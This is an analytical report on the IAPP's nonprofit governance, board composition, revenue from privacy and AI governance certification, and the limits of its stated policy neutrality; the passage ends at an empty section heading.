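# The IAPP's nonprofit structure, policy neutrality and business model behind its AI governance work

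## What the IAPP is and who controls it

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a US nonprofit association for people whose job is to manage how organizations handle personal data and, more recently, how they use artificial intelligence. It trains, examines and certifies them, runs conferences, and publishes news and research. It dates from 2000 and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. The IAPP's *About* page lists more than 90,000 members in 155 countries and over 160 local chapters.

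The IAPP focused only on privacy for about two decades. In May 2023 it opened the AI Governance Center, which provides training, certification, events and research on AI governance, meaning the rules, checks and responsibilities an organization uses to control the AI it builds or buys. Ashley Casovan was the center's managing director in mid-2025, according to the IAPP's *Staff* page. The matching certification, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), is for people who oversee the use of AI in organizations. The annual summit's title now includes a descriptor besides "privacy" for the first time, according to *Global data-protection, AI pros set to converge on DC for IAPP summit* (Newman and Swift, 2026).

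The IAPP's large membership has no formal say in how it is run, so finding out who controls it requires looking at its tax category and bylaws.

### A business league whose members are people

The IAPP is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers "business leagues", chambers of commerce, real estate boards and professional football leagues. Most charities and universities are instead exempt under section 501(c)(3).

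The IRS, the US tax agency, defines a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest that exists to promote that interest, not to run an ordinary business for profit. Its activities must improve conditions for a whole line of business, and none of its net earnings may go to private individuals. It may lobby if the lobbying is relevant to its purpose, though the IAPP describes itself as policy neutral. Donations to the IAPP are not tax-deductible, according to ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, a page that collects the association's tax filings.

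The IRS puts trade associations and professional associations in the same class, so whether the IAPP is a trade association hardly matters for tax purposes. The IRS's *IRC 501(c)(6)* includes corporations among the "persons" who can form a business league, so members can be firms or individuals. The IRS's *Common business interest* extends "business" to professions.

In ordinary speech, though, a trade association has companies as its members and speaks for them. The IAPP's bylaws open membership to "any natural person", so a lawyer at Google can join but Google cannot. (The IAPP was once looser about this. *A Call for Agility* (2010), its tenth-anniversary white paper, described a survey of 336 "member organizations".) "Professional association" is therefore the better label, but the purposes in the bylaws include enhancing the business opportunities open to privacy and AI governance professionals,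 as well as their skills. That gives the association an interest in there being more such work, whoever sits on its board.

### How the bylaws distribute power

The bylaws sort members into four categories. Professional Members work on privacy, AI governance or related duties inside an organization. Business Members advise or sell to other organizations, for example as lawyers, consultants or vendors. Academics form the third category, and people in government and nonprofit bodies form the fourth. A member's category affects which board seats they can hold, but no member has a vote.

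The IAPP's sitting directors elect new directors from a slate that a six-person nominating committee draws up after considering what the leadership needs. The past chair leads the committee, which also includes the current chair, the vice chair, the chief executive and two other directors. The IAPP has 90,000 members, but the bylaws contain no procedure for them to put up a rival candidate. Self-perpetuating boards of this kind are common among foundations and museums, which have no members to consult.

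The board may have 3 to 23 directors. They serve five-year terms, with about a fifth of the seats coming up each year, and must then leave the board for a year unless they are serving as chair or chief executive. Any member in good standing may qualify, but Business Members may hold no more than a third of the seats, and a director who becomes a Business Member during a term must offer to resign. Only a Professional Member may become chair or vice chair. The vice chair automatically becomes chair and then past chair, so when the directors choose a vice chair, they also choose who will run the nominating committee a couple of years later.

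The chief executive holds an unusually strong position in this structure. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, but the post has no term limit and comes with full board membership and seats on the nominating, finance and executive committees. The executive committee sets the board's agenda and reviews the chief executive's performance, so the chief executive sits on the committee that reviews them. They also help choose future directors through the nominating committee. They have only one vote among several in each case, and their influence is perhaps modest, but ordinary members have no such vote.

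The board can amend the bylaws by a simple majority at any regular or special meeting, but it needs three-fourths of its members to remove a director. On a board of 17, nine directors could therefore rewrite the rule that requires 13 votes for removal. The same nine could lift the cap on Business Members, open the chair to vendors or give members the vote. The board can also create new membership categories at its sole discretion, and the cap depends on how it draws those categories. The cap therefore binds the directors only as long as they choose to keep it, and nobody else in the association can hold them to it. The IAPP is still subject to Pennsylvania nonprofit law, under which it incorporated, and to the IRS. The only other body with authority of its own is the Certification Advisory Board, which controls exam content and pass marks.

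### What the IAPP told the tax authorities

US tax-exempt bodies file an annual return, Form 990, under penalty of perjury. The IAPP's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 agrees with the bylaws on who controls the association. The IAPP answered "No" to whether members or anyone else could elect directors, and "No" to whether any governance decision needed approval from outside the board. It also answered "No" to whether it had members, although its membership stood at about 75,000 that year. That answer is correct in the legal sense of "member", which means somebody with a share in governance.

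The return lists 18 voting directors and counts all but one, chief executive J. Trevor Hughes, as independent. On this form, independence concerns only a director's pay from the IAPP and business dealings with it. A director whose employer is heavily affected by privacy or AI law still counts as independent.

None of the 17 were paid, and the IAPP put their average time at 0.4 hours a week, or roughly 21 hours a year. ProPublica's figures for 2024 also show that every director except Hughes was unpaid. One director did receive $17,459 in 2018 and $31,779 in 2019. ProPublica also flags "conflict of interest transactions" in the returns for 2018 to 2020 but doesn't describe them. The 2022 return reports none.

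According to its 2022 return, the IAPP had a written conflict-of-interest policy and required directors to disclose their interests each year. But it had no written whistleblower policy, and it did not give every director a complete copy of the return before filing.

Twenty-one hours a year gives a director time to attend meetings and read the papers for them, but not to run the organization. The board holds the formal power, but much of the practical power probably lies with Hughes and the senior staff, who work full time and know the business far better than directors who meet a few times a year.

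### The board in 2026

In late November 2026 the IAPP listed 17 directors. Sorted by employer (the officers' employers come from the IAPP's announcement of February 2026), they are:

- In-house at companies, 11 directors: Barbara Cosgrove of Workday (chair), Christina Montgomery of General Motors (vice chair), Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard (past chair), Lara Liss of GE HealthCare (treasurer), Monika Tomczak-Górlikowska of Prosus (secretary), Kristie Chon Flynn of Google, Jessica Gan Lee of OpenAI, Erik Neuenschwander of Apple, Oliver Draf of Volkswagen, Simon McDougall of ZoomInfo and Stephan Geering of Instructure
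- At law firms and consultancies, 5 directors: Anna Gamvros of A&O Shearman, Brian Hengesbaugh of Baker McKenzie, Travis LeBlanc of Cooley, Susan Hintze of Hintze Law and Harvey Jang of Hinoki Consulting
- On the IAPP's staff, 1 director: Hughes

Lee, Geering and Hengesbaugh joined in 2026, as Julie Brill and Faith Myers left. The three newcomers and all the officers were still in place in late November, and Hughes was still chief executive. Geering has moved since February from Anthology to Instructure, both education software companies.

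Jang, formerly Cisco's chief privacy officer, now runs a consultancy. A director who becomes a Business Member has to offer to resign. Jang's category may not have changed yet, since the IAPP sets it when a member joins or renews, or Jang may have offered to resign and the board declined. If all five lawyers and consultants count as Business Members, the board is at its limit, because five of 17 directors is under a third and six would be over. The IAPP does not list directors' membership categories, so this count is based on their employers and could be off by one or two.

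Nobody on the list works for a university, a regulator or an advocacy group. Some directors used to be regulators. Geering, for example, was deputy data protection commissioner of a Swiss region. The board's membership was once a little more varied. From 2015 to 2018 it included Jennifer Stoddart, a former privacy commissioner of Canada, and Peter Hustinx, a former European Data Protection Supervisor. Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner, served from 2022 to at least 2024.

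### Why a club of privacy officers became this

In *In the Beginning … An Early History of the Privacy Profession*, Clearwater and Hughes (2013) wrote that the field had essentially no active professionals in the 1970s and 1980s and at least 13,000 by the time of writing. This is partly an insider's account, since Hughes is the same person discussed earlier. In *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection*, Swire called it the first detailed history of the profession. Swire was the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy in 1999 and 2000, and recalled that very few professionals were available to interpret the new privacy laws or comply with them.

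Companies created the job of chief privacy officer, and the people appointed to it sought one another out. The IAPP said in 2010 that it grew out of those contacts. It had about 100 members in 2000, according to McGrail in *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*. Its first chair was Agnes Bundy Scanlan, the privacy officer of Fleet Bank, who had asked what the job was when the bank's human resources director first suggested it.

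In 2002 the board hired Hughes, who had been running the Network Advertising Initiative, an online advertising industry group. Bryant's *Celebrating 20 years* puts the membership at 300 by then. Hughes told Business NH Magazine that the association had a volunteer board and no headquarters (*After 25 Years, IAPP Leader Sees Demand Skyrocketing*).

Among 300 people who mostly held the same new job, it was natural for a board of peers to choose other peers, and the arrangement would have drawn little attention. It is unclear whether members could vote then. Sellers of privacy services did hold senior positions. *So you want to be a Privacy Professional* (Schiavone, 2003) identifies Schiavone as chief executive of ePrivacy Group and as the association's vice president and a board member. The cap on Business Members may have been a response to this kind of overlap, but that is a guess.

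Clearwater and Hughes also limited their subject to privacy professionals and privacy lawyers, and left policy leaders and advocates to other historians. The present board likewise consists mostly of privacy professionals and lawyers.

### Practitioners, or their employers?

A favorable reading of this structure is that the directors are senior people who do the work the IAPP trains others to do, and that they serve unpaid. On this reading, the cap stops consultancies and software vendors from turning a training body into a sales channel, and the rule about the chair keeps the top seat with people who do the job in-house.

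One argument for not letting members elect the board is that a large firm could more easily capture an elected one. Anyone in the world who pays the dues can become a member, so the firm could sign up a few thousand employees and vote in its own slate.

The cap guards against conflicts of interest only among people who sell to privacy and AI governance departments. It doesn't limit people who work for the companies that privacy and AI laws regulate, and they hold 11 of the 17 seats. The distinction between buyers and vendors made reasonable sense in privacy, but it makes less sense in AI governance. OpenAI and Google are vendors in the ordinary sense, because they sell AI systems to organizations whose AIGP holders are supposed to oversee those systems. Yet an in-house lawyer at OpenAI fits the definition of a Professional Member, so the cap doesn't apply to them and they are eligible to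 be chair.

None of this is evidence that directors vote as their employers would like. They sit as individuals, and without the board's minutes an outsider cannot tell whether they do. There is at least one small sign that the IAPP does not simply protect its directors' employers. General Motors employs the IAPP's vice chair, yet in October 2026 the IAPP's Washington director, Zweifel-Keegan, described the company's $220 million settlement with 36 attorneys general over drivers' data as a win for driver privacy in *A view from DC*. This is only one column, and reporting news is different from deciding what the association teaches or certifies.

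Still, the unfavorable reading seems stronger on the question of control. The board's good features depend on the directors continuing to want them, and the members those features are meant to serve cannot make the directors keep them. A member who dislikes the AI Governance Center's direction can write to the board, hope the nominating committee offers them a seat, or let their membership lapse.

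## Where the money comes from

In 2022, membership dues made up less than a quarter of the money the IAPP earned from its own activities. Most of the rest came from courses, exams and conference places, which nonmembers can also buy, so the IAPP is likely to lose only part of a person's spending when their membership lapses.

Form 990 calls these earnings "program service revenue", as distinct from gifts, grants and investment returns. The IAPP had $53.6 million of it in 2022, according to the return on ProPublica:

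| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training and certification | $18.9 million | 35% |
| Events | $18.7 million | 35% |
| Membership dues | $12.9 million | 24% |
| Advertising and publications | $3.1 million | 6% |

ProPublica's summaries for 2023 and 2024 give only the total, as does the summary of the 2023 return on Intellispect, another site that compiles nonprofit filings. The shares may have shifted since 2022.

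Training and events bring in nearly the same amount, but events cost more to run. In 2022 the IAPP spent $7.1 million on conferences and meetings, or 38 cents for each dollar of events revenue. Its certification expenses were $2.7 million, or 14 cents for each dollar of training and certification revenue. Both figures exclude staff, software and marketing, so they don't show profit margins. Still, an online course can take a thousand more people at little extra cost, while a conference that size would need more rooms and food.

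Companies also pay to reach the people at these events. The IAPP offers event sponsorship as a way for organizations to increase their visibility, and it has promoted its 2026 summit in Australia partly as a chance to watch vendors' demonstrations. The 2022 return has no separate line for income from sponsors and exhibitors, which presumably falls under events, so its share is unknown.

The IAPP's main customers are professionals and the employers who pay for them, not advertisers. Advertising and publications together brought in $3.1 million, only 6% of program service revenue. The IAPP classed $1.4 million of this as unrelated business revenue, meaning income from trade outside its exempt purpose, which the IRS may tax. After deductions, it reported no taxable income from this. Some of the advertisers sell to the IAPP's members. For example, the IAPP ran an advertisement for the software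 vendor RadarFirst inside its own article announcing AIGP training.

### Growth, and how much of it comes from AI

By ProPublica's figures, program service revenue grew by 30% between 2019 and 2024, with a collapse in between.

| Year | Program service revenue | Change on year before | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $49.1 million | +19% | $39.5 million |
| 2020 | $29.2 million | −41% | $31.2 million |
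| 2021 | $37.7 million | +29% | $38.0 million |
| 2022 | $53.6 million | +42% | $53.8 million |
| 2023 | $59.3 million | +11% | $60.4 million |
| 2024 | $63.7 million | +8% | $60.1 million |

US consumer prices rose by roughly 23% over the same five years, so real growth was more like 6%.

By the end of 2024, AI had not raised the IAPP's revenue on the scale that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation did in 2018, though the AIGP exam only went on sale in 2024. Program service revenue rose by $13.6 million, or 49%, in 2018, when the regulation took effect, and by $10.2 million over 2023 and 2024 combined. The sharpest rise in the table came in 2022, before the AI Governance Center opened in May 2023. That rise looks like recovery from the pandemic, and growth slowed after it.

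The filings don't report AI income separately. They count AIGP courses as training, tickets bought for the AI sessions as events, and fees from new members who came for AI as dues. Some of this income may replace privacy income, since a person with one training budget may take the AIGP instead of a second privacy certification. The 2023 return lists AI governance among the IAPP's credentials, and Lucido's *International Association of Privacy*, a page of pay data drawn from the returns, shows that the IAPP had added it to its mission statement by 2024.

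### What one person pays

Prices give another way in. The IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page sets out the exam fee and the renewal terms, the IAPP's *AI Governance Professional (AIGP) Online Training* page gives the price of the course, and the IAPP's *AI Governance* is the official textbook, published in 2026. The membership price of $295 a year comes from Training Camp's *AIGP Certification*, a training company's guide that cites the IAPP's store. A certification lasts two years, so one cycle costs:

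| Item | Member | Nonmember |
|---|---|---|
| Online training | $995 | $1,195 |
| Textbook | $85 | $95 |
| Exam | $649 | $799 |
| Membership for two years | $590 | None |
| Maintenance fee, first term | Dues cover it | Exam fee includes it |
| **Total for the first two years** | **$2,319** | **$2,089** |
| Each further two-year term | $590 | $250 |

Joining looks like a bargain at the checkout, because the member discounts come to $360 and the first year's dues are $295. The second year's dues reverse this, and the member ends the cycle $230 worse off than the nonmember, although they also get the IAPP's other membership benefits. (The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) tells nonmembers that they must pay a $250 maintenance fee for two years. If that came on top of the exam fee, the gap would nearly vanish, but the exam page says the fee is included.)

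Only the exam is compulsory for AIGP certification. The IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*, in a 2024 edition, sets no prerequisites, so a nonmember who passes on the first attempt could get certified for $799. In that edition, a retake costs $475 for members and $625 for nonmembers. Candidates can also buy a set of practice questions for $50 or $60, according to the IAPP's *AIGP Practice Exam Digital* page.

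Live teaching costs more. At the 2026 Global Summit, a two-day AIGP class cost members $1,545, 19% more than the $1,295 charged for two-day privacy classes, according to the IAPP's *Register Now* page. At an October 2026 conference, the IAPP sold the same AIGP class with the exam included for $1,645. The exam added only $100 to the price there, though on its own it cost $450 at the same conference and costs at least $649 in the IAPP's store. The IAPP may discount the bundled exam because people who pass go on to pay for renewals.

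### What a thousand trainees would bring in

If 1,000 people joined the IAPP for the first time, took the online course, bought the textbook and sat the exam once, all at member list prices, they would pay about $2.0 million in the first year, or 3.2% of program service revenue in 2024. Their second year of dues would add $0.3 million.

That is probably too high, because many AIGP buyers are already IAPP members. Fourteen of the textbook's chapter authors list an AIGP after their names, and 13 of them also list at least one of the IAPP's privacy certifications. Textbook authors are not a random sample, but a privacy association's first customers for an AI certificate would naturally be its own members. Existing members pay no new dues, and under the 2024 handbook anyone who already holds an IAPP certification pays the lower retake price for the exam. A thousand such buyers would bring in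 about $1.6 million, or 2.4%.

Employers buying in bulk would pay even less. The IAPP says it has more than 1,400 customers for organizational membership, which includes bulk discounts on training. Its *Live Online Privacy and AI Governance Training* page refers groups to the sales team for a discount but doesn't give a rate. If an employer bought only the online course for 1,000 employees at 20% off, the IAPP would take in $0.8 million, or 1.2%.

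Actual discounts may well be deeper than 20%, at least on dues. In 2022 the IAPP's roughly 75,000 members paid an average of about $171 in dues, far below today's list price. Part of the gap comes from cheap group memberships. The IAPP's *Group Membership* page offers government agencies and nonprofits ten memberships for $1,000.

When the AIGP exam launched in 2024, the IAPP said that more than 4,000 people had signed up for AIGP training. At today's member price for the online course, they would have paid about $4.0 million. The IAPP's program service revenue for 2023 and 2024 totaled $123 million, which is $15.9 million more than if it had repeated its 2022 figure in both years. AI training could therefore explain about a quarter of that growth while making up only about 3% of the revenue, assuming that the courses didn't displace privacy courses and that few people got discounts.

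### How many people hold the AIGP

There seems to be no official count of AIGP holders. The news site AlgeriaTech reports fewer than 4,000 worldwide, but the figure is secondhand and probably out of date.

The IAPP has granted more than 100,000 certifications of all kinds, according to White, in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification*. The number of people certified is lower, because one person can hold several: Tobey has three regional privacy certifications, one in program management and one in technology. The number of certifications still in force is also lower, since some holders will have let theirs expire.

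### From one exam to a subscription

The exam fee is a single payment, but the certification expires after two years. To renew it, a holder must submit evidence of 20 continuing education credits and pay for the next term. Nonmembers pay a $250 maintenance fee, while members who keep up their dues pay nothing extra, according to the IAPP's *Certification Maintenance Fee* page. If employers value the certification, holders have a reason to keep paying the IAPP even if they don't use its events or newsletters.

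Some people become IAPP members only because membership comes with a training course. The training company Global Knowledge, for example, includes an exam voucher and a year's IAPP membership in its AIGP course. To maintain their certification after that year, these members must pay either membership dues or the maintenance fee.

The credits bring in less income than they appear to. The IAPP does sell them indirectly, since the AIGP online course carries 13 credits and the textbook carries 5. But White's article about the 100,000th certification is also eligible for credits, so a holder can earn some by reading the news. A frugal holder could probably collect most of their 20 credits for very little money. Requiring credits also makes sense because AI law and practice change fast, and a certificate from 2024 is weak evidence of what its holder knows in 2028.

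Recurring revenue from the AIGP alone is still modest. Four thousand nonmembers would pay $0.5 million a year in maintenance fees, and four thousand members would pay $1.2 million in dues at list price, though many of those members already pay dues to maintain a privacy certification. The maintenance fee appears to cover all of a person's certifications, so adding an AIGP to a privacy certification brings in no second fee, but it may make the holder less likely to leave.

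The IAPP as a whole held $22.9 million of deferred revenue at the end of 2023, according to Intellispect. This is money customers had paid in advance, such as for the remaining months of a membership or a place at a future conference. It equaled 39% of that year's program service revenue.

### Surpluses and the reserve

The IAPP reported a surplus of $2.5 million in 2023 and $11.2 million in 2024. Investment income and gains from selling assets supplied about two-thirds of the 2024 surplus. Without them, the IAPP would have had a loss of about $0.6 million in 2023 and a surplus of about $3.9 million in 2024. That improvement came from a $4.5 million rise in program service revenue and a slight fall in expenses.

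The IAPP's surpluses from 2019 to 2024 totaled $54.1 million. Only $9.5 million of that came from program service revenue in excess of expenses. Investment income and asset sales provided $25.6 million. Most of the rest arrived between 2020 and 2022, as "other revenue" and a $3.4 million government grant. Pandemic relief or insurance for canceled events would fit those dates, but that is a guess.

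At the end of 2024 the IAPP had net assets of $94.7 million, enough to cover about 19 months of spending at that year's rate. Program service revenue fell by $20 million in 2020, and these assets could cover an annual shortfall of that size for more than four years.

The IAPP had $72.3 million of net assets at the end of 2022, so it did not need AI to survive when it opened the AI Governance Center. It faced milder financial pressure, because its core business was roughly breaking even and pay and benefits for about 300 staff cost $35.9 million in 2023. Offering courses and exams in a new subject would be a sensible response, although the accounts can't show that this was the motive.

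### Who gains when sales rise

The IAPP paid Hughes, its chief executive, $1.17 million in 2024, up from $0.89 million the year before. Almost all of the increase came from a larger bonus. Lucido puts the base salary at $618,461, up 3%, and the bonus at $555,771, up 89%.

Hughes's bonus rose in the same year as the surplus, which suggests a link, but the other executives' bonuses don't fit that pattern. The chief operating officer's and chief information officer's bonuses fell in 2024, and the chief knowledge officer's barely changed. Hughes's bonus may have rewarded several years' work or something other than financial results. According to the 2022 return, the board uses independent reviewers and data on comparable jobs to set the chief executive's pay.

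The incentive is clearer among sales staff. In 2021 an enterprise sales executive, whose job is to sell to organizations rather than individuals, earned $429,354, more than anyone at the IAPP except Hughes. In 2023 another employee with a background in enterprise sales received $57,503 in base salary and a $255,121 bonus, which looks like commission. If it is, a salesperson earns more when a company enrolls 50 employees in AIGP training than when it enrolls five, whether or not the additional employees need the course.

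## What policy neutrality permits and excludes

The IAPP stays out of most arguments about what the law should be, but since at least 2017 it has asked governments to require or encourage trained staff. A law that required companies to train their staff in AI governance would probably increase IAPP course sales more than any sales bonus would.

### The IAPP's wording

On its current *About* page, the IAPP calls itself "policy neutral" without defining the phrase. It was more explicit in a background sheet from about 2018, where it also called itself a "non-policy" association and said that it "does not advocate or lobby for any policy position on issues related to privacy". It said it would give space at its conferences and in its publications to people with widely varying views, but would take no position of its own "beyond its mission to define, support and improve the privacy profession".

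Ashley Casovan, the head of the IAPP's AI Governance Center, explained this neutrality to a Canadian House of Commons committee studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a proposed AI law. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she said the IAPP is neutral because any set of rules needs people to put it into practice. For the same reason, she said, it makes one exception and advocates for "the professionalization of our field".

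So the IAPP claims to take no side on what the rules should be, except for rules about who does the work.

### Neutrality as a choice

US tax law doesn't require the IAPP to be neutral on policy. As a business league, it may lobby without the limit on amount that applies to charities. The main tax cost falls on dues. Businesses cannot deduct lobbying expenses, so an association that lobbies must generally either tell its members what share of their dues paid for lobbying or pay a tax on that amount itself.

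The IAPP's published bylaws contain no neutrality clause either. They permit any lawful activity open to a Pennsylvania nonprofit, as long as it doesn't endanger the tax exemption, and they let the board set policies. The directors could therefore end neutrality by an ordinary majority vote, without amending the bylaws. It is unclear whether they ever formally adopted it.

"Policy work" can mean at least four things, and the IAPP disclaims only some of them:

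- Tracking is recording which laws exist and what they require. The IAPP's researchers, for example, estimated that 82% of the world's population lived under a comprehensive national privacy law in January 2025.
- Commentary is a writer's judgment of a law or proposal, such as a newspaper column.
- Advocacy is urging a government or the public to adopt a policy, for instance in a response to a consultation.
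- Lobbying is a narrower form of advocacy, in which someone tries to influence particular legislation or official decisions by contacting the people who make them. Legal definitions vary.

The IAPP openly does the first two. Its chief executive, Hughes, told British parliamentarians in March 2025 that it was "not a lobbying or campaigning body", according to APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025). (APPG AI is a group of members of both houses of Parliament with an interest in AI. It calls its record of the meeting a "creative transcript", so the wording may not be exact.)

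### What the lobbying records show

The tax returns are consistent with Hughes's statement but are weak evidence for it. In the 2022 return on ProPublica, the IAPP left the line for lobbying fees blank and answered "No" when asked whether it had engaged in political campaigns. Intellispect lists lobbying fees of $0 for 2023. The 2024 summary on ProPublica has no lobbying line.

The fee line covers only payments to outsiders, so it would never include the time that Casovan, an employee, spent on the Canadian bill. Lobbying by staff belongs in Schedule C, an attachment to the return that includes a part for business leagues with membership dues. The IAPP answered "No" in 2022 when asked whether it was such an organization, so it did not have to complete that part, although it reported income from dues on the same return. This may be a mistake, or the IAPP may have been applying the same legal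 reasoning it used when it told the IRS that it had no members. Either way, the return shows little about the IAPP's lobbying beyond the fact that it reported no hired lobbyists.

General web searches turn up no IAPP entry in the US federal lobbying disclosures or the EU's Transparency Register, though a search of the registers themselves could still find one. Even a confirmed absence from the US disclosures would not rule out efforts to influence policy, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts testimony to congressional committees and comments that answer a public request in the Federal Register. A confirmed absence from the EU register would be more informative, because that register covers more activities, including consultation responses and events meant to influence EU policy, and the IAPP has a managing director for Europe who follows EU policymaking closely.

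Other organizations in the field do appear in public records of lobbying and policy comments. Wisconsin's lobbying register lists the *State Privacy and Security Coalition, Inc*, a multi-industry group that offers lawmakers its expertise on state privacy laws. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, responded to a US government request for comment on AI accountability (CIPL, 2023). A web search found no IAPP response to that request, but the search did not cover the full docket.

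Better evidence comes from NIST, the US standards agency, which published a list of everyone who answered its request for information on a planned privacy framework in 2018 and 2019. The framework, a voluntary guide to managing privacy risk, was closely related to the IAPP's subject. The list includes ISACA, which certifies IT auditors, and the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, but not the IAPP.

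The IAPP did take part later, when the subject changed to staffing. Fennessy, now the IAPP's chief knowledge officer, wrote in *NIST Privacy Framework nearing completion* in 2019 that NIST had invited the IAPP to a workshop in Boise to speak about the privacy workforce. An IAPP team presented a chart showing how closely one of the IAPP's certifications matched the draft framework. Fennessy also encouraged readers to send comments to NIST.

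### The exception in practice

Two years earlier, the IAPP had already proposed to NIST that standard government procurement contracts require privacy training. The proposal appears in *Comments of the International Association of Privacy Professionals* (2017), a response to a request about the cybersecurity workforce. The document also asks for federal money to study and develop university programs, and it describes the IAPP's courses and certifications. Its appendix lists more than 70 skills and tasks in a draft government framework that the IAPP's training covered. The IAPP was therefore offering the kind of training that contractors would have needed under its proposal.

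Casovan made a more specific request in Canada, telling the committee that the AI bill should provide for an AI officer or a similar designated role, with appropriate training. She pointed to privacy officers in British Columbia and Quebec, a US executive order that required federal agencies to name chief AI officers, and a British private member's bill. She promised to send the committee draft legislative text. Offering lawmakers wording for a bill is lobbying in the ordinary sense, whether or not a statute defines it that way.

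Casovan used "we" when she recommended the AI officer, but offered to answer questions about the rest of the bill in her personal capacity. Canada still had no general AI law in late 2025, when the government consulted on a new AI strategy. Casovan says in *Building a Canadian AI strategy* that the IAPP took part to argue for professionalization. The IAPP column *Government's AI strategy consultation an opening for privacy folks* encouraged privacy professionals to submit their own views on the rest of the strategy.

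Casovan's version of neutrality, which states the exception, describes the IAPP's conduct fairly well. The unqualified phrase "policy neutral" on the *About* page does not, because a duty to appoint an AI officer is itself a policy. Members could reasonably disagree about that duty, since somebody has to pay the officer. According to APPG AI's summary of the London discussion, smaller companies already struggle with the cost of expertise.

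The exception also seems to favor requests that bring in customers. A law could protect AI officers from dismissal for doing their job, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does for data protection officers. That would help the profession but create little demand for courses. Casovan's opening statement covered appointment and training but did not mention such protection, though the written text may have.

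### Two columns from Washington

The IAPP prints a notice above its opinion pieces. In it, the IAPP describes itself as policy neutral and explains that it publishes opinion so that members can hear "a broad spectrum of views". Newspapers have a similar arrangement, under which a columnist's opinions belong to the columnist. It works less neatly when the columnist is Zweifel-Keegan, whose byline carries an IAPP job title. (In October 2026 the notice above Zweifel-Keegan's column referred to "contributed" opinion pieces, which suggests outside writers. The December version lacks the word, but that may just be a different template.)

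Zweifel-Keegan's October column, *The one-two punch is a knockout for driver privacy*, covers the General Motors settlement over drivers' data. Much of it is legal reporting. For example, it compares a federal order, which bans GM from selling driver data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, with the states' looser terms, which will allow such sales after the ban if drivers expressly consent. But according to the summary under the headline, the case shows why privacy laws "strengthen consumer protection enforcement". That is a judgment about the value of such laws. Someone who thinks ordinary consumer protection law is enough would dispute it, and a legislator who wanted a new privacy law could quote it.

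The December column, *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement*, covers proposals to regulate how fast AI companies develop their systems. Zweifel-Keegan explains that earlier laws treated an AI model as a finished product to be tested before release. The newer proposals address recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build its successor. One bill in the US House would require companies to report every quarter how much of their research they had automated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

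Describing these proposals is tracking, but Zweifel-Keegan also writes that recent events have exposed "cracks" in the older approach and calls a report that warned of rapid acceleration a "watershed". An opponent of speed limits could accept the description of the House bill but probably not those two words. Zweifel-Keegan is also skeptical in places, calling recursive self-improvement "a loosely defined concept". The column reads more like analysis than the GM column does, although both contain opinions.

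It is reasonable to treat commentary as advocacy once it makes a recommendation. An employee can point out gaps in a law, but saying that legislators should pass a particular bill to fill them is advocacy. Doing so under an IAPP job title would be hard to reconcile with the notice, even if the IAPP disowned the opinion. The GM summary line is fairly close to a recommendation of this kind.

The GM column doesn't look like a favor to directors' employers, and neither does the December one, since speed limits would restrict companies like OpenAI. But two columns by the same employee can't establish that the IAPP publishes a wide range of views. To check that, someone would have to sort a year or two of its opinion pieces by author and argument.

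### Who benefits from neutrality

In its 2018 background sheet, the IAPP justifies its neutrality by saying it runs a "big tent". Its members came from start-ups and very large companies, government agencies and campaigning groups, and advertising technology firms and the authorities that supervise them. They disagree about the law, so any position would put the IAPP at odds with some of them.

*Miscellaneous networks*, a page from the Global Privacy Assembly, the international body of data protection authorities, reports that a number of authorities pay for their staff's IAPP memberships and that many commissioners attend IAPP conferences. The IAPP sometimes sponsors side events at the assembly's annual conference. Regulators could hardly keep up these ties with an association that lobbied against them, and companies would be wary of one that lobbied for bigger fines. The IAPP relies on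 income from dues, courses and events, so it has a commercial reason to keep both groups involved.

The best argument for neutrality, though the IAPP doesn't make it, is that members can't vote out the directors who would speak for them. If the IAPP took a side on, say, limits on the speed of AI development, the board could use the members' name to support the views of the directors' employers. Neutrality prevents this, so anyone who dislikes how the IAPP chooses its board should want it to stay neutral.

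The following arguments against neutrality are this report's analysis, not complaints from named critics. One is that the IAPP's silence helps those who are already being heard. Apple, General Motors, Google and Workday each sent NIST comments on the privacy framework, and each now employs an IAPP director. Companies like these don't need the IAPP to speak for them. A privacy or AI governance manager who thinks the law is too weak may be unable to say so publicly without upsetting their employer, and the IAPP won't say it for them. Where there is no AI law, the IAPP's silence makes it slightly easier for that to continue. But this argument holds only if the IAPP would side with the manager when it spoke, which is far from certain with its present board.

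The choice of topics and speakers seems a more serious problem, because the IAPP can influence policy that way without taking a position. The London meeting in March 2025 had six listed speakers, three from the IAPP's staff and one each from BT, GE HealthCare and ZoomInfo. Lara Liss of GE HealthCare and Simon McDougall of ZoomInfo are on the IAPP's 2026 board. None of the six spoke for a regulator, a university or a campaigning group. Janine McKelvey of BT argued that common principles across countries would reduce costs and red tape for businesses. Hughes called for tens or even hundreds of thousands more AI governance professionals. APPG AI's summary of the discussion described recognized professional certifications as "essential".

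The event lasted 90 minutes, and the parliamentary group that co-hosted it may have chosen some of the speakers. Still, without anyone needing to lobby for a bill, the parliamentarians heard prepared remarks about AI governance only from companies that have to comply with the rules and from the association that trains their staff.

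## How the model shapes the AI Governance Center

The IAPP began selling AI governance training less than five months after it opened the AI Governance Center. It announced the center in a May 2023 letter, where it reported that its directors had approved the center unanimously. It also told privacy professionals that their skills would carry over to AI and that many of them were already doing the work. It cited a survey it had run with FTI Consulting, in which more than half of the respondents who were designing AI governance said they were building on a privacy program.

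Hughes said in Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance* that privacy professionals still had to learn about subjects such as algorithmic bias, and that the IAPP would professionalize the field "as quickly and as well as we possibly can".

### The advisers

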